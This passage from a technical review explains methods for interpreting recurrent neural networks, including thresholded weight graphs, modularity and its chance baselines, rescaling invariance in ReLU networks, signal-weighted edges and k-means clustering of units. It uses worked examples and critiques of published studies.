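3. Keep or drop the signs. Dropping them means working with absolute values, so that −0.5 counts as a stronger connection than 0.3.
4. Choose a threshold. An absolute threshold keeps every weight above a fixed size, such as 0.2. A proportional one keeps a fixed share, such as the strongest 1%. With an absolute threshold, a network whose weights are larger overall gets more edges. With a proportional threshold, every network of the same size gets the same number, even if only a handful of its weights matter.
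5. Delete the weaker edges and draw the rest.

Studies differ in which connections they keep and what they record about each one. *Modelling chronic stress as excitation-inhibition perturbation in recurrent working-memory networks* (2026) counts any non-zero weight between two units as a connection and keeps its weight, direction and sign. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, keep only the strongest 10% of connections, then discard their signs, directions and remaining differences in strength. Scores calculated from such different graphs are not directly comparable.

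### Four units and two thresholds

Suppose a plain RNN has four ReLU units with the recurrent weights below, and all its other recurrent weights are zero.

| Edge | Weight | Kept at 0.4 | Kept at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 1→2 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 2→3 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 3→4 | 0.25 | no | yes |
| 4→3 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

At a threshold of 0.4, the graph has two separate pieces. Unit 1 feeds itself and unit 2, while unit 4 feeds unit 3. At 0.2, the pieces join, and units 3 and 4 form a cycle. Someone who saw only the graph at 0.4 might conclude that the network does two unrelated things.

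The cycle between units 3 and 4 is a very poor memory, although it looks like one in the graph. Without other input, a value of 1 in unit 3 becomes 0.25 in unit 4 and then 0.125 back in unit 3, so only about 0.003% of it is left after ten steps. Unit 1's self-loop keeps 90% of its value at each step, which leaves 35% after ten. The product of the weights around a loop is therefore more informative than the loop's presence.

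Shakiba and colleagues also remove self-connections, so their construction would lose both loops. With a low enough threshold, the graph of this network would be a chain, 1–2–3–4, that doesn't show the network's only useful memory.

### What chance produces

In a layer of 512 units, keeping the strongest 1% of a recurrent matrix leaves about 2,621 edges, or roughly five outgoing and five incoming edges per unit. If those edges fell at random, the graph would still contain plenty of apparent structure:

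| Pattern | Tempting interpretation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | A unit that controls many others | The busiest unit has about 13 outgoing edges |
| Self-loop | A unit that sustains its own value | 5 units |
| Two units with edges both ways | A two-unit memory | 13 pairs |
| Cycle through three units | A signal that circulates | 44 cycles |
| Outgoing edges all of one sign | A unit that only excites or only inhibits | 1 in 16 units with five edges |

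A single three-unit cycle in such a graph is therefore not a discovery, although 400 would be. To test whether a pattern is more common than chance would produce, one can shuffle the entries of the matrix many times and compare the original count with the counts in the shuffled versions. Shuffling changes the arrangement of the weights but keeps their distribution. For cycles, a stricter shuffle also keeps each unit's number of edges, since a few units with many edges can create many cycles on their own. Showing that training produced the pattern also requires a comparison with the graph of an untrained network.

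Some interpretations also depend on the architecture. In a plain RNN, a strong self-loop can sustain a value. An LSTM unit doesn't need one, because its forget gate can preserve the cell state. The unit's most important connection to itself therefore does not appear in any of the four graphs. The same is true of a GRU unit whose update gate stays near 0.

Signs are easiest to interpret in ReLU networks, where activations are never negative and a negative weight can only lower the receiving unit's input. In a tanh network, a negative weight from a unit with a negative activation raises that input. A tanh unit's sign can also be flipped without changing the network's outputs, so the overall sign of its outgoing edges is arbitrary. The product of the signs around a cycle is not arbitrary, because flipping a unit changes the signs of both its incoming and its outgoing edge in the cycle.

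### Modularity and its baseline

Modularity, $Q$, measures whether a graph falls into groups. For an undirected graph with $m$ edges, it is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ have an edge and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ is the number of edges at unit $i$, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is the share of edges that lie inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For example, if two triangles are joined by one edge and each triangle is a group, six of the seven edges lie inside a group, a share of 0.857. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so $Q$ is 0.357.

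Zero is the natural baseline for $Q$ only when the groups are fixed in advance. Usually an algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest $Q$, and there are so many possible groupings that it finds one with a high $Q$ even in a random graph. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* demonstrates this numerically and analytically. *When are networks truly modular?* concludes that one can call a graph modular only after comparing it with random graphs.

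The effect is large in sparse graphs. *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021) cites a result that the best $Q$ is above 2/3 in random graphs where every node has three neighbours. When the number of neighbours, $d$, is large, the best $Q$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 1% graph above, where each unit has about ten neighbours, that suggests a chance level of around 0.3. The same paper gives a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for several real networks, so a random graph of this density could be as modular as the less modular real ones. Raising the threshold removes edges and so tends to raise the chance level further.

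### The same network with a different graph

In a ReLU network, the size of a single weight is partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply unit 2's bias and all its incoming weights in the four-unit example by 4, including those from the input, and divide all its outgoing weights by 4. Since ReLU($4z$) equals 4 × ReLU($z$), unit 2's activation becomes four times as large, but it sends the same amount to each unit as before. If its activation was 0.5, it sent 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to unit 3, and now its activation is 2 and it sends 2 × 0.075 = 0.15. The other units' activations and the network's outputs stay the same for every input, as long as unit 2 starts at zero or its starting value is also multiplied by 4.

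The graph changes, although the network computes exactly what it did before. The weight of edge 1→2 grows from 0.6 to 2.4, and that of edge 2→3 shrinks from 0.3 to 0.075, so edge 2→3 is now missing at both thresholds. At the 0.2 threshold, the graph splits into two pieces again.

Avoiding a threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Modelling chronic stress* measures how much of the connection weight goes both ways:

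$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\min(|W_{ij}|, |W_{ji}|)}{\sum_{i\neq j}|W_{ij}|}$$

For the four-unit network, this reciprocity is 0.5/1.65, or about 0.30. After the rescaling it is 0.5/3.225, or about 0.16.

*Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) derives every rescaling of this kind that a recurrent ReLU network allows. If unit $j$ has scaling factor $\alpha_j$, the weight from $k$ to $j$ is multiplied by $\alpha_j/\alpha_k$. These factors cancel in a self-loop and in the product of the weights around a cycle. The self-loop's weight of 0.9 and the cycle's product of 0.125 are therefore the same in every rescaled version of the network, whereas the weight of 0.3 on edge 2→3 could be any positive number.

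This freedom comes from a property that *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) calls positive homogeneity, which means that multiplying the function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Tanh lacks this property. For example, tanh(4 × 0.5) is 0.96, while 4 × tanh(0.5) is 1.85. Weights in tanh networks therefore have a definite scale.

Tanh units can still differ greatly in activity. Suppose one unit stays between −0.05 and 0.05 and has an outgoing weight of 0.3, and another ranges from −0.9 to 0.9 and has an outgoing weight of 0.1. Their largest possible contributions are 0.015 and 0.09, but a weight threshold of 0.2 keeps only the first unit's edge. Tanh is also nearly linear this close to zero, so even the rescaling works approximately for units like the first. Multiplying an input of 0.05 by 4 and dividing the outgoing weight by 4 changes the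 contribution by only about 1%.

### Guided and unguided networks

Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, used weight graphs to compare two ways of learning the same task. The network must apply lookup tables to strings of three bits. If table t1 turns 001 into 010 and table t2 turns 010 into 110, the answer for "001 t1 t2" is 110. There are eight tables and 64 ways to apply two of them in a row. The hardest test uses compositions of two tables that were never combined in training, so a network can't succeed by memorising pairs.

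All the networks have a GRU encoder that reads the input and a GRU decoder that produces the output, each with 512 units. The decoder has an attention mechanism, which weighs the input words at each output step. Baan and colleagues trained five guided networks with a penalty for attending to the wrong word, and five unguided networks without it. The networks were otherwise identical. On new compositions, the guided networks scored between 69% and 97%, and none of the unguided ones scored more than 6%.

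Baan and colleagues graphed the encoder's recurrent weights into the update gate, leaving out those between −0.2 and 0.2. For the decoder, they graphed the weights from the input into the update gate, with a threshold of 0.17. Averaged over guided and unguided networks, these thresholds kept about the strongest 1% of weights. The graphs of the unguided networks looked cluttered. The graphs of the guided networks had a few units with many strong weights, mostly of one sign. They checked their observations about the weights across all five networks of each kind.

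That is weaker evidence of modular structure than it may seem. Baan and colleagues judged the graphs by eye and did not compare them with random ones. The thresholds were absolute, and 1% was the average across the two kinds of network, so one kind could have had considerably more edges than the other. Some of the clutter might reflect larger weights. They also acknowledge that they did not adjust the weights for the activity of the sending units.

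Their second analysis gave numbers. They trained a probe to tell from the encoder's activations which table the network was currently reading, ranked the units by probe weight, much as Dalvi and colleagues had done, and added units until accuracy reached 95% of what the full layer gave. They called the resulting set a functional group. They repeated this for the current time step and for the values of the decoder's gates:

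| Predicted | Read from | Guided: group size (accuracy) | Unguided: group size (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current table | Encoder hidden state | 2 (98%) | 35 (93%) |
| Current step | Encoder hidden state | 2 (100%) | 40 (95%) |
| Current table | Decoder update gates | 22.2 (96%) | 52 (51%) |
| Current table | Decoder reset gates | 20.8 (96%) | 44 (50%) |

Both kinds of encoder contain the information, but the guided ones concentrate it in far fewer units. The unguided decoders have less of the information available. Even all their gates together were enough to identify the table only about half the time, compared with 12.5% for always guessing the most common table. The guided decoders also used their gates more selectively. Some of their update gates were often fully open, while those of the unguided decoders were mostly shut.

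In the guided networks, 93% of the units in the functional groups were among the 5% of units with the strongest absolute weights, which are the weights the graphs are based on. Chance would give 5%. The figure is based on only ten or so units, from five networks with about two units per group, but a coincidence is still very unlikely. So in these networks, strong weights did help identify units from which information is easy to read.

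Baan and colleagues infer that these units very likely play an essential role. Another explanation is that strong incoming weights push a unit's activation towards its extreme values, which makes the unit easy for a probe to read even if the decoder doesn't use it.

### Pruning and retraining

To test whether the strongly connected units were enough, Baan and colleagues kept only the 5% of units with the largest weights in each guided encoder and decoder, about 26 units in each, and removed the rest. Accuracy on new compositions fell from 82.3% to 12.4%. They then retrained the small networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and accuracy rose to 92.5%. The improvement over the original networks may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the five guided networks average 87% in the paper's full list of results, while 82.3% matches the mean of the first three.

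They conclude that most of the units do not contribute to the compositional solution. The fall to 12.4% is evidence against this for the original networks, which could not do the task without the weakly connected units. But the fall doesn't show what those units contributed. Removing 486 units changes the sum that reaches every remaining gate, so the network could fail even if the removed units had supplied only a steady background input. Replacing each removed unit with its average activation would show whether they supplied more than that.

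The retraining shows that 26 units in each half are enough to solve the task, and that the surviving weights are a workable starting point. The second finding is informative because Baan and colleagues mention earlier work in which smaller networks failed to learn the task. But retraining changes the weights, and the remaining units can take over work that others used to do, so the retrained network's success doesn't show which units held the solution in the original. The missing control is a set of 26 randomly chosen units, retrained in the same way. If it also reached about 90%, the strength of a unit's connections would have been irrelevant.

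Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to the graphs. Baan and colleagues moved parts of an unguided network into a guided one, froze them, and retrained the rest with guidance. If the tidy recurrent weights were essential to the guided solution, swapping in the recurrent weights of an unguided network should have caused serious damage. The accuracies on new compositions were:

| Part taken from an unguided network | Accuracy |
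|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Whole encoder | 17% |
| Encoder's recurrent weights | 79% |
| Encoder's input weights | 89% |
| Whole decoder | 12% |
| Decoder's recurrent weights | 91% |
| Decoder's input weights | 60% |
| Decoder's embeddings (its input vectors) | 31% |

The recurrent weights were replaceable, at least when the other parts could adapt. The decoder's input weights and embeddings mattered far more. Two networks could have quite different graphs of recurrent weights without that difference explaining why only one generalises.

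### Groups in a network modelled on mouse cortex

Shakiba and colleagues compared eleven versions of a plain ReLU network built from measurements of mouse visual cortex, with one unit for each recorded neuron in a small region (312 in the main experiment). Some versions started with weights based on correlations between the neurons' activity. Some also placed the units at the neurons' real positions and penalised long connections during training. They trained the versions on three decision tasks, 20 times each, and calculated $Q$ from the binary graph of the strongest 10% of weights.

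Three versions reached a $Q$ of about 0.4 to 0.5, while weakly constrained ones stayed near 0.1. With 312 units and 10% of connections, each unit has at least 30 or so neighbours, and the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule suggests a chance level below 0.2. The high values therefore look real and the low ones look like chance. (For a different measure, small-worldness, Shakiba and colleagues compared their networks with 1,000 random graphs, which would have been just as useful for $Q$.)

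High modularity was neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy, though. The version with the highest accuracy on the first two tasks (98.5% and 88.0%) was much less modular than the three above. One of the highly modular versions scored only 62.8% on the first task, about the same as the simplest network's 62.5%.

The low $Q$ of the accurate version might also be partly an effect of the threshold. By a separate measure, its weights were highly concentrated. If fewer than 10% of them mattered, a proportional threshold would have filled the graph with weak edges that hide the grouping of the strong ones. Trying thresholds of 2% and 5% would test this. The networks also use ReLU units, so the sizes of individual weights depend partly on the scale each unit reached under the training penalty.

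### Groups in activity but not in weights

A network can also divide its work between groups of units that are barely visible in its weights. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained a GRU to separate two mixed chaotic signals. They split its units into halves in advance and penalised mutual information between them to encourage each half to specialise in one signal.

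Tomoda and colleagues then calculated $Q$ for these two halves without a threshold, once from the absolute correlations between the units' activities and once from the absolute weights of the GRU's candidate matrix, added to their transpose to remove direction. Averaged over 20 runs, $Q$ was 0.375 for activity and 0.088 for weights. Because they fixed the groups beforehand, the chance level is close to zero, so 0.088 is a real but weak effect. Without the mutual-information penalty, $Q$ for weights was −0.005.

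Correlations and weights are different quantities, so 0.375 and 0.088 can't be compared directly. A better comparison is with networks that Tomoda and colleagues trained without their usual penalty on large weights. In those networks, the activity score stayed about the same, at 0.380, while the weight score fell to 0.013. Their candidate weights alone would have shown almost no trace of a clear division of labour. The scores leave out the two gate matrices, which could contain some of the missing structure.

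During training, the groups also appeared in the activity before they appeared in the weights. This makes sense if small changes spread over many weights, which a threshold graph would delete, are enough to separate two groups of units.

### Clusterability without a threshold

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, avoided the choice of threshold by keeping every weight. They treated the absolute weights as the strengths of undirected connections and used an algorithm to divide the units into 12 groups $X_1, \dots, X_{12}$. They scored the division by its normalised cut:

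$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the connections that leave group $i$. The denominator is the total connection weight of all the units in the group. Each fraction is the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it, so a low n-cut means well-separated groups. For the baseline, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and repeated the whole procedure.

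In networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout (randomly silencing units during training) and pruned to a tenth of their weights, the average n-cut was 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffled versions. Each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. Dividing the n-cut by 12, the number of groups, shows that about 70% of a group's connection weight leads outside it, compared with 77% in a shuffled network. The difference is statistically very clear, but the groups are far from separate modules.

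The grouping seemed to come from learning. Networks trained on random images that they could not learn were no more clusterable than their shuffles, while networks that memorised a smaller set of random images were more clusterable than theirs. Comparison with shuffles also showed that a lower n-cut does not always mean better grouping. A penalty on absolute weights lowered the n-cut of unpruned digit networks from 10.02 to 9.06, but their shuffled versions averaged 6.50. The score fell because the weights were uneven, and their arrangement was worse than random.

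Filan and colleagues tried to train networks to be clusterable, but training could have lowered the n-cut just by rescaling ReLU units, without making the network more modular. They prevented this by resetting the incoming weights of each hidden unit to the same overall size after every training step.

They studied only feed-forward and convolutional image networks. The measure would be easy to apply to a recurrent matrix, with the shuffling done inside that matrix, but their results are not evidence that recurrent networks are clusterable.

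### How much the threshold leaves out

A graph of the strongest 1% of connections omits nearly all of the network. If the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, those connections make up only 3.6% of the total absolute weight, and the strongest 10% make up 26%. Trained weights often have more extreme values than a bell curve, which would increase these shares, but the omitted connections can easily still hold most of the total.

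Edges below the threshold can together outweigh the visible ones. Suppose a unit receives one weight of 0.5 and 500 weights of 0.02, and all the senders have activations of 1 or −1. With a threshold between 0.02 and 0.5, the graph shows only one input to the unit. If the 500 small contributions all have the same sign, their sum has a magnitude of 10, twenty times that of the strong edge's contribution. Even if their signs are random, the magnitude of their sum is typically about 0.45.

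Varying the threshold at least shows whether a pattern depends on it. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) does this for a language model with a recurrent state, using a matrix that passes activity between neurons from one layer to the next. This is not a recurrent weight matrix in the usual sense. Most of its entries looked like noise with a bell-shaped distribution, but there was an excess of large positive values. At a threshold of 1.2, where the excess begins to dominate, 46,820 edges remained among 8,192 neurons, fewer than six per neuron.

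Lowering the threshold made the graph more modular at first, with a peak near 1.0. Modularity then stayed almost constant until the graph had well over a million edges, while the modularity of random graphs and of random matrices built in the same way quickly fell to zero. This curve is much better evidence than a graph at a single threshold, but it comes from only one matrix, chosen as representative. The noise argument also relies on the matrix being a product of two narrow ones, so the same cut-off rule may not suit an ordinary LSTM.

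In gated networks, no fixed threshold can be right for all time steps, because gates change the effective strength of a connection. In a GRU, unit $k$ contributes $R_{jk}\,r_{t,k}\,h_{t-1,k}$ to the candidate of unit $j$, where $r_{t,k}$ is the reset gate of unit $k$. The update gate of unit $j$, $u_{t,j}$, then determines how much of the candidate enters its new state. For example, a connection with a weight of 0.5 has an effective weight of about 0.41 when both gates are at 0.9 and 0.005 when both are at 0.1, but the graph shows the same edge in both cases.

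### Weighting edges by the signal they carry

A better measure of an edge is the signal that passes along it, which is the weight multiplied by the sender's activation. Xin and colleagues used this product for the connections from hidden units to output labels. For a recurrent edge and a chosen set of time steps $C$, the average signal is

$$S_{jk}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} R_{jk}\,h_{t-1,k}$$

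where $|C|$ is the number of steps in the set.

In *Interpreting neurons in an LSTM network*, Galstyan and Khachatrian drew edges this way for a network that converts Armenian written in Latin letters back into Armenian script. The network was a simplified version of the one in *Automatic transliteration with LSTM* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and Khachatrian, 2016). One LSTM reads the text forwards and another backwards. Their outputs pass through a hidden layer to the output layer, which assigns an Armenian letter to each Latin one.

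The letter "t" can stand for three Armenian letters. One of them, ծ, usually appears as "ts" in Latin script, so the network has to detect whether the next letter is an "s". For every neuron, Galstyan and Khachatrian compared the distribution of its activations on "t"s that should become ծ with the distribution on other "t"s. They drew the neurons with the largest differences, using darker colours for larger differences. The width of the line between two neurons showed the average signal from the lower neuron to the higher one, and its colour showed the signal's sign.

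In the resulting graph, the backward LSTM's neurons were darker than the forward LSTM's and had thicker lines into the hidden layer. This is correct, since only the backward LSTM has already processed the letter after the "t". For the "s" in "ts", which should produce no letter of its own, the useful information was more likely to come from the forward LSTM, which has already processed the "t". Few graphs of this kind have been checked against a case where the correct result is so clear in advance.

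Unlike a graph of weights, this graph is specific to one decision. The same neuron can matter for several decisions; neuron 70 of the forward LSTM, for example, helped with both "s" and "h". Galstyan and Khachatrian also found that even the simplest decisions involved too many neurons to be fully explained, so their graphs show only the top ten or twelve in each group. Their weighted lines run between layers rather than between the units of one LSTM, but the formula above applies to recurrent connections in the same way.

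Using signals corrects for the scale of the sender but not the scale of the receiver. In the four-unit example, the rescaling leaves the signal on edge 2→3 at 0.15 but makes every signal arriving at unit 2 four times as large. Dividing each signal by the typical size of the receiver's total input removes this effect. In a gated network, one would also multiply each signal by the relevant gate values at each step.

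The average signal along an edge can be a poor measure of how much information the edge carries. A tanh unit that alternates between 0.9 and −0.9 sends an average signal of zero, while a unit stuck at 0.8 sends a large constant signal that works like a bias. Better measures are the standard deviation of the signal, or the difference between its averages in two kinds of case, such as "t"s that should become ծ and "t"s that should not.

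A strong signal may still not affect the output, for instance if another edge cancels it. Deleting the edge, or replacing its signal with the average, would test that. The test is worthwhile because Dräger deleted blocks of couplings and found that one was dispensable and another was not.

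## Grouping neurons into clusters and reading the centroids

Units can share a job without having strong connections to each other, as in the networks where Tomoda and colleagues found clear groups in the activity but hardly any in the weights. Clustering looks for such groups by comparing the units themselves. Each unit first gets a profile, a list of numbers that describes it, and an algorithm then puts units with similar profiles into the same group. Researchers interpret the average profile of each group, its centroid, instead of hundreds of separate units. (Clustering time steps instead of units gives groups of whole-network states, which is a different method.)

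### Choosing a profile

The choice of profile limits what a cluster can mean:

| Profile of a unit | What the members of a cluster share | How they can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Average response to each word | The words that change them | Their effect on the output |
| Variance of activity on each task | The tasks in which they take part | What they encode during those tasks |
| Activity at each time step | When they are active | What information they carry |
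| Incoming and outgoing weights | Their connections | How active they are |

The clusters also depend on how the algorithm treats signs. An algorithm that compares signed profiles would probably separate the two cells that Ming and colleagues found responding to "buy" and "sell" in opposite directions, even though the sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary. Comparing absolute values avoids this, but it also hides whether a unit responds to different words in the same direction or in opposite directions.

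Scale causes a similar problem. Units that barely vary have profiles close to zero and tend to form their own cluster, whatever they respond to. Dividing each profile by its largest value prevents this, but it also gives a nearly inactive unit as much weight as a highly active one.

### K-means on six neurons

The most common algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centroids. It assigns each unit to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its members, and repeats both steps until no unit changes group. If $p_i$ is the profile of unit $i$ and $m_c$ is the centroid of group $C_c$, the algorithm is trying to minimise

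$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\,\sum_{i \in C_c} \lVert p_i - m_c \rVert^2, \qquad m_c = \frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{i \in C_c} p_i$$

No step can increase this sum, so the algorithm always stops, but different starting centroids can lead to different groupings. The usual remedy is to run it many times and keep the grouping with the lowest sum.

Suppose six neurons have these made-up profiles over two tasks, where a higher number means more involvement:

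| Neuron | Task A | Task B | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | First |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | First |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | First |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Second |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Second |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Second |

The mean of the first three neurons is (0.85, 0.117), and the mean of neurons 4 and 5 is (0.15, 0.8). If these two points are the centroids, neuron 6 is 0.52 from the first and 0.46 from the second. K-means must assign every neuron to a group, so neuron 6 joins the second group, and that group's centroid moves to (0.27, 0.7). No other neuron changes group, and the algorithm stops.

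The second centroid describes a neuron that works mainly on task B and a little on task A. Neuron 5 fits this description fairly well, but neuron 4 has almost nothing to do with task A, and neuron 6 is equally involved in both tasks. Three identical neurons at (0.27, 0.7) would have the same centroid. Reporting the range along with the mean would show the difference, since involvement in task A runs from 0.1 to 0.5 within this group.

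Neuron 6's assignment is also fragile. If its measured profile had been (0.52, 0.47), it would have been slightly closer to the first centroid and joined the other group.

### How many clusters

Researchers often choose $k$ by the silhouette score, which compares a unit's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the average distance from unit $i$ to the other members of its group, and $b_i$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the unit fits its group well, a score near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative score suggests it is in the wrong group. One tries several values of $k$ and keeps the one with the highest average score.

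In the example, neuron 1 has a silhouette score of 0.88 and neuron 6 only 0.11. The average over all six neurons is 0.66. With three groups, neuron 6 is in its own group, but the average falls to 0.54, partly because a group of one scores 0 by convention. Choosing the grouping with the higher average therefore leaves neuron 6, the mixed neuron, in a larger group whose centroid obscures its behavior. The individual scores are worth reporting as well because they reveal this problem.

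### One network, twenty tasks

In the best-known use of this method on recurrent networks, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues in 2019 trained networks of 256 units to perform 20 tasks from animal neuroscience. In some tasks, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction. In others, it had to pick the stronger of two stimuli or remember a stimulus through a delay. A separate input specified the task.

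Each unit's profile consisted of its task variance on the 20 tasks. If $r_i(j,t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at time $t$ when the network receives stimulus $j$, its task variance for task A is

$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A) = \big\langle \operatorname{Var}_j\,[\,r_i(j,t)\,] \big\rangle_t$$

Task variance is the variance in a unit's activity across stimuli at each moment, averaged over time. It measures how much the activity depends on the stimulus, so a unit that stays at 0.9 for every stimulus has a task variance of zero. A unit whose activity depends only on which task is under way also has a task variance of zero, and Yang and colleagues left such units out. They divided each remaining unit's task-variance profile by its largest value, ran k-means with 2 to 30 clusters, and chose the number of clusters by silhouette score.

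Yang and colleagues reported about 15 clusters, though the network in their figure has 12. Most clusters were involved in a particular subset of tasks. They then disabled one cluster at a time by setting its outgoing weights to zero and tested the network on every task. One cluster was specialised for responding in the opposite direction, and two others for choosing between stimuli, one for each of the network's two input channels. A fourth was involved in choices both with and without a memory delay, so the network had evidently reused the same neurons for both.

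Units within a cluster could still have quite different incoming and outgoing weights, because they preferred different stimulus directions. These centroids therefore suggest that a cluster's units take part in the same tasks, but not necessarily that they do the same thing.

For pairs of tasks, Yang and colleagues introduced a simpler measure, the fractional task variance:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)-\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)+\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

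The ratio is 1 for a neuron that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. If the numbers in the six-neuron example were task variances, the ratios would be 0.80, 0.60, 0.89, −0.80, −0.56 and 0. A histogram of them would show that neuron 6 is in the middle, which the centroids did not show. But the ratio ignores overall variance, so a neuron that hardly varies in either task can still have a ratio of 1.

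The histograms showed several kinds of relationship between tasks. Some pairs of tasks used almost separate sets of units. In other pairs, every unit that took part in one task also took part in the other. The histogram for one pair had a peak at each end and a third in the middle. Both tasks in that pair presented two stimuli in two channels, and the network had to base its choice on one channel and ignore the other. Units specialised for one task or the other formed the end peaks, and a group shared by both tasks formed the middle peak.

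Removing the first specialised group made the network fail the first of these tasks but left the others intact, and removing the second group made it fail the second task, which is a double dissociation between groups of units. Removing the shared group damaged all the tasks that involved choosing between stimuli. Clustering led to an explanation of the computation here, because the weights into and between the groups suggest how it works. Each specialised group excited itself and inhibited the other, both excited the shared group, and the input that signalled one task inhibited the group for the other.

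These clusters depend on the design of the network. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings, and the activation function mattered most. Among the networks that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of those with softplus or ReLU units had over five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had two. Two was the smallest number the search allowed, so "two clusters" may simply mean that there were none. (Tanh networks can still specialise, as Saha and colleagues found, in directions that mix many units.)

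The order of training also affected the units' roles. When networks learned tasks one after another, with a penalty for changing weights important to earlier tasks, most units had mixed roles in the two channel-selection tasks. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks showed a comparable mixture.

### Splitting tasks into periods

Using a single variance per task can put units that work at different stages of the task in the same cluster. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) therefore computes each unit's variance separately for each task period, such as the stimulus, the memory delay and the response. Sorting the units and periods revealed blocks of units that varied in periods with similar demands.

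The response periods alone involved two clusters. One was for tasks in which new information arrives during the response and the network has to react at once, and the other was for tasks in which it has to respond from memory. If each neuron were described by only one number per task, these clusters might seem to be for different tasks, when the difference is in how the network produces its response.

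Researchers still use fractional task variance. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) calculates it for every pair of tasks in 20 networks, each trained on five tasks. In one representative network, the researchers also silenced shared and specialised clusters by holding their activity at zero throughout each trial. They recorded how many trials the network completed and how accurate it was on those trials, which helps distinguish a failure to respond from a wrong choice.

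### Clusters defined by timing

In *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, Liu, Bayle and colleagues (2023) grouped units by their activity over time. Their main data were recordings from 727 electrode contacts in the brains of 13 people with epilepsy, who tried to detect very faint targets. Before each target, a cue appeared on the same side of the screen (valid) or the opposite side (invalid).

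They also trained a plain recurrent network on a simplified version of the task. It had 50 ReLU units, 40 of them excitatory and 10 inhibitory. Each unit's profile was its average activity at every time step in three conditions, namely a detected target after a valid cue, a detected target after an invalid cue, and no target. The k-means procedure compared these trajectories moment by moment, adding up the absolute differences. Among solutions with two to ten clusters, five had the highest silhouette score. (The brain recordings gave ten clusters, of which five distinguished seen from unseen targets, so the two fives are a coincidence.)

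Four of the network's five clusters were more active for seen than for unseen targets. The times are in milliseconds after the target appeared:

| Cluster | Units | When activity was higher for seen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 8 | 110–300 |
| Sustained | 20 | 140–750 |
| Late accumulation | 8 | 300–730 |
| Reorienting | 11 | 170–230 |

That leaves three units for the fifth cluster. The different timings are expected, because the algorithm sorted the units by when they were active. The differences between seen and unseen targets are more informative, but with fainter targets, only one late cluster showed a significant difference.

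Liu and colleagues then disabled clusters by setting all their weights to zero. Without the Sustained or the Late accumulation cluster, the network detected fewer targets. Without the Reorienting cluster, it failed specifically on targets that followed an invalid cue, unless the targets were very strong. This last result is the best support for a label, because general damage from removing 11 of the 50 units would probably have affected validly cued targets as well. The result for the Sustained cluster is harder to interpret, because that cluster has 20 units, two fifths of the network. Removing random sets of 20 units would show how much of the damage was due only to the number removed.

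The weights between clusters fit the "reorienting" label. This cluster's excitatory units connected strongly to the inhibitory units of the Sustained and Late accumulation clusters, so they could interrupt processing of the cued side when the target appeared on the other. However, each connection strength is an average over many weights, such as the 16 × 8 = 128 weights from the Sustained to the Reorienting excitatory units. Like a centroid, such an average can hide a few strong connections among many weak ones.

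Liu and colleagues also correlated each network cluster's average activity with that of the matching brain cluster. For the Sustained, Late accumulation and Reorienting clusters, the match was significantly better in the trained network than in an untrained one, so the resemblance is less likely to come only from the timing of the inputs.

### Clustering units and inputs together

Ming and colleagues profile each unit by its average responses to thousands of words. Because these profiles are long, their tool, RNNVis, groups the words at the same time as the units. It links every unit to every word, and the strength of each link is the unit's expected response to that word. An algorithm called spectral co-clustering then divides the units and words into groups so that strongly linked ones end up together. Each group of units is described by the words grouped with it. One word group consisted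 roughly of prepositions.

RNNVis also calculates a centroid for each group of words and draws the words nearest the centroid in the largest type. This makes the most typical words easy to see but leaves little space for the exceptions. To show how a group of units relates to a group of words, it averages the expected responses over all pairs of units and words. Positive and negative responses can cancel in this average. If one unit rises by 0.4 at "buy" and another in the same group falls by 0.4, their average is zero, although both respond strongly.

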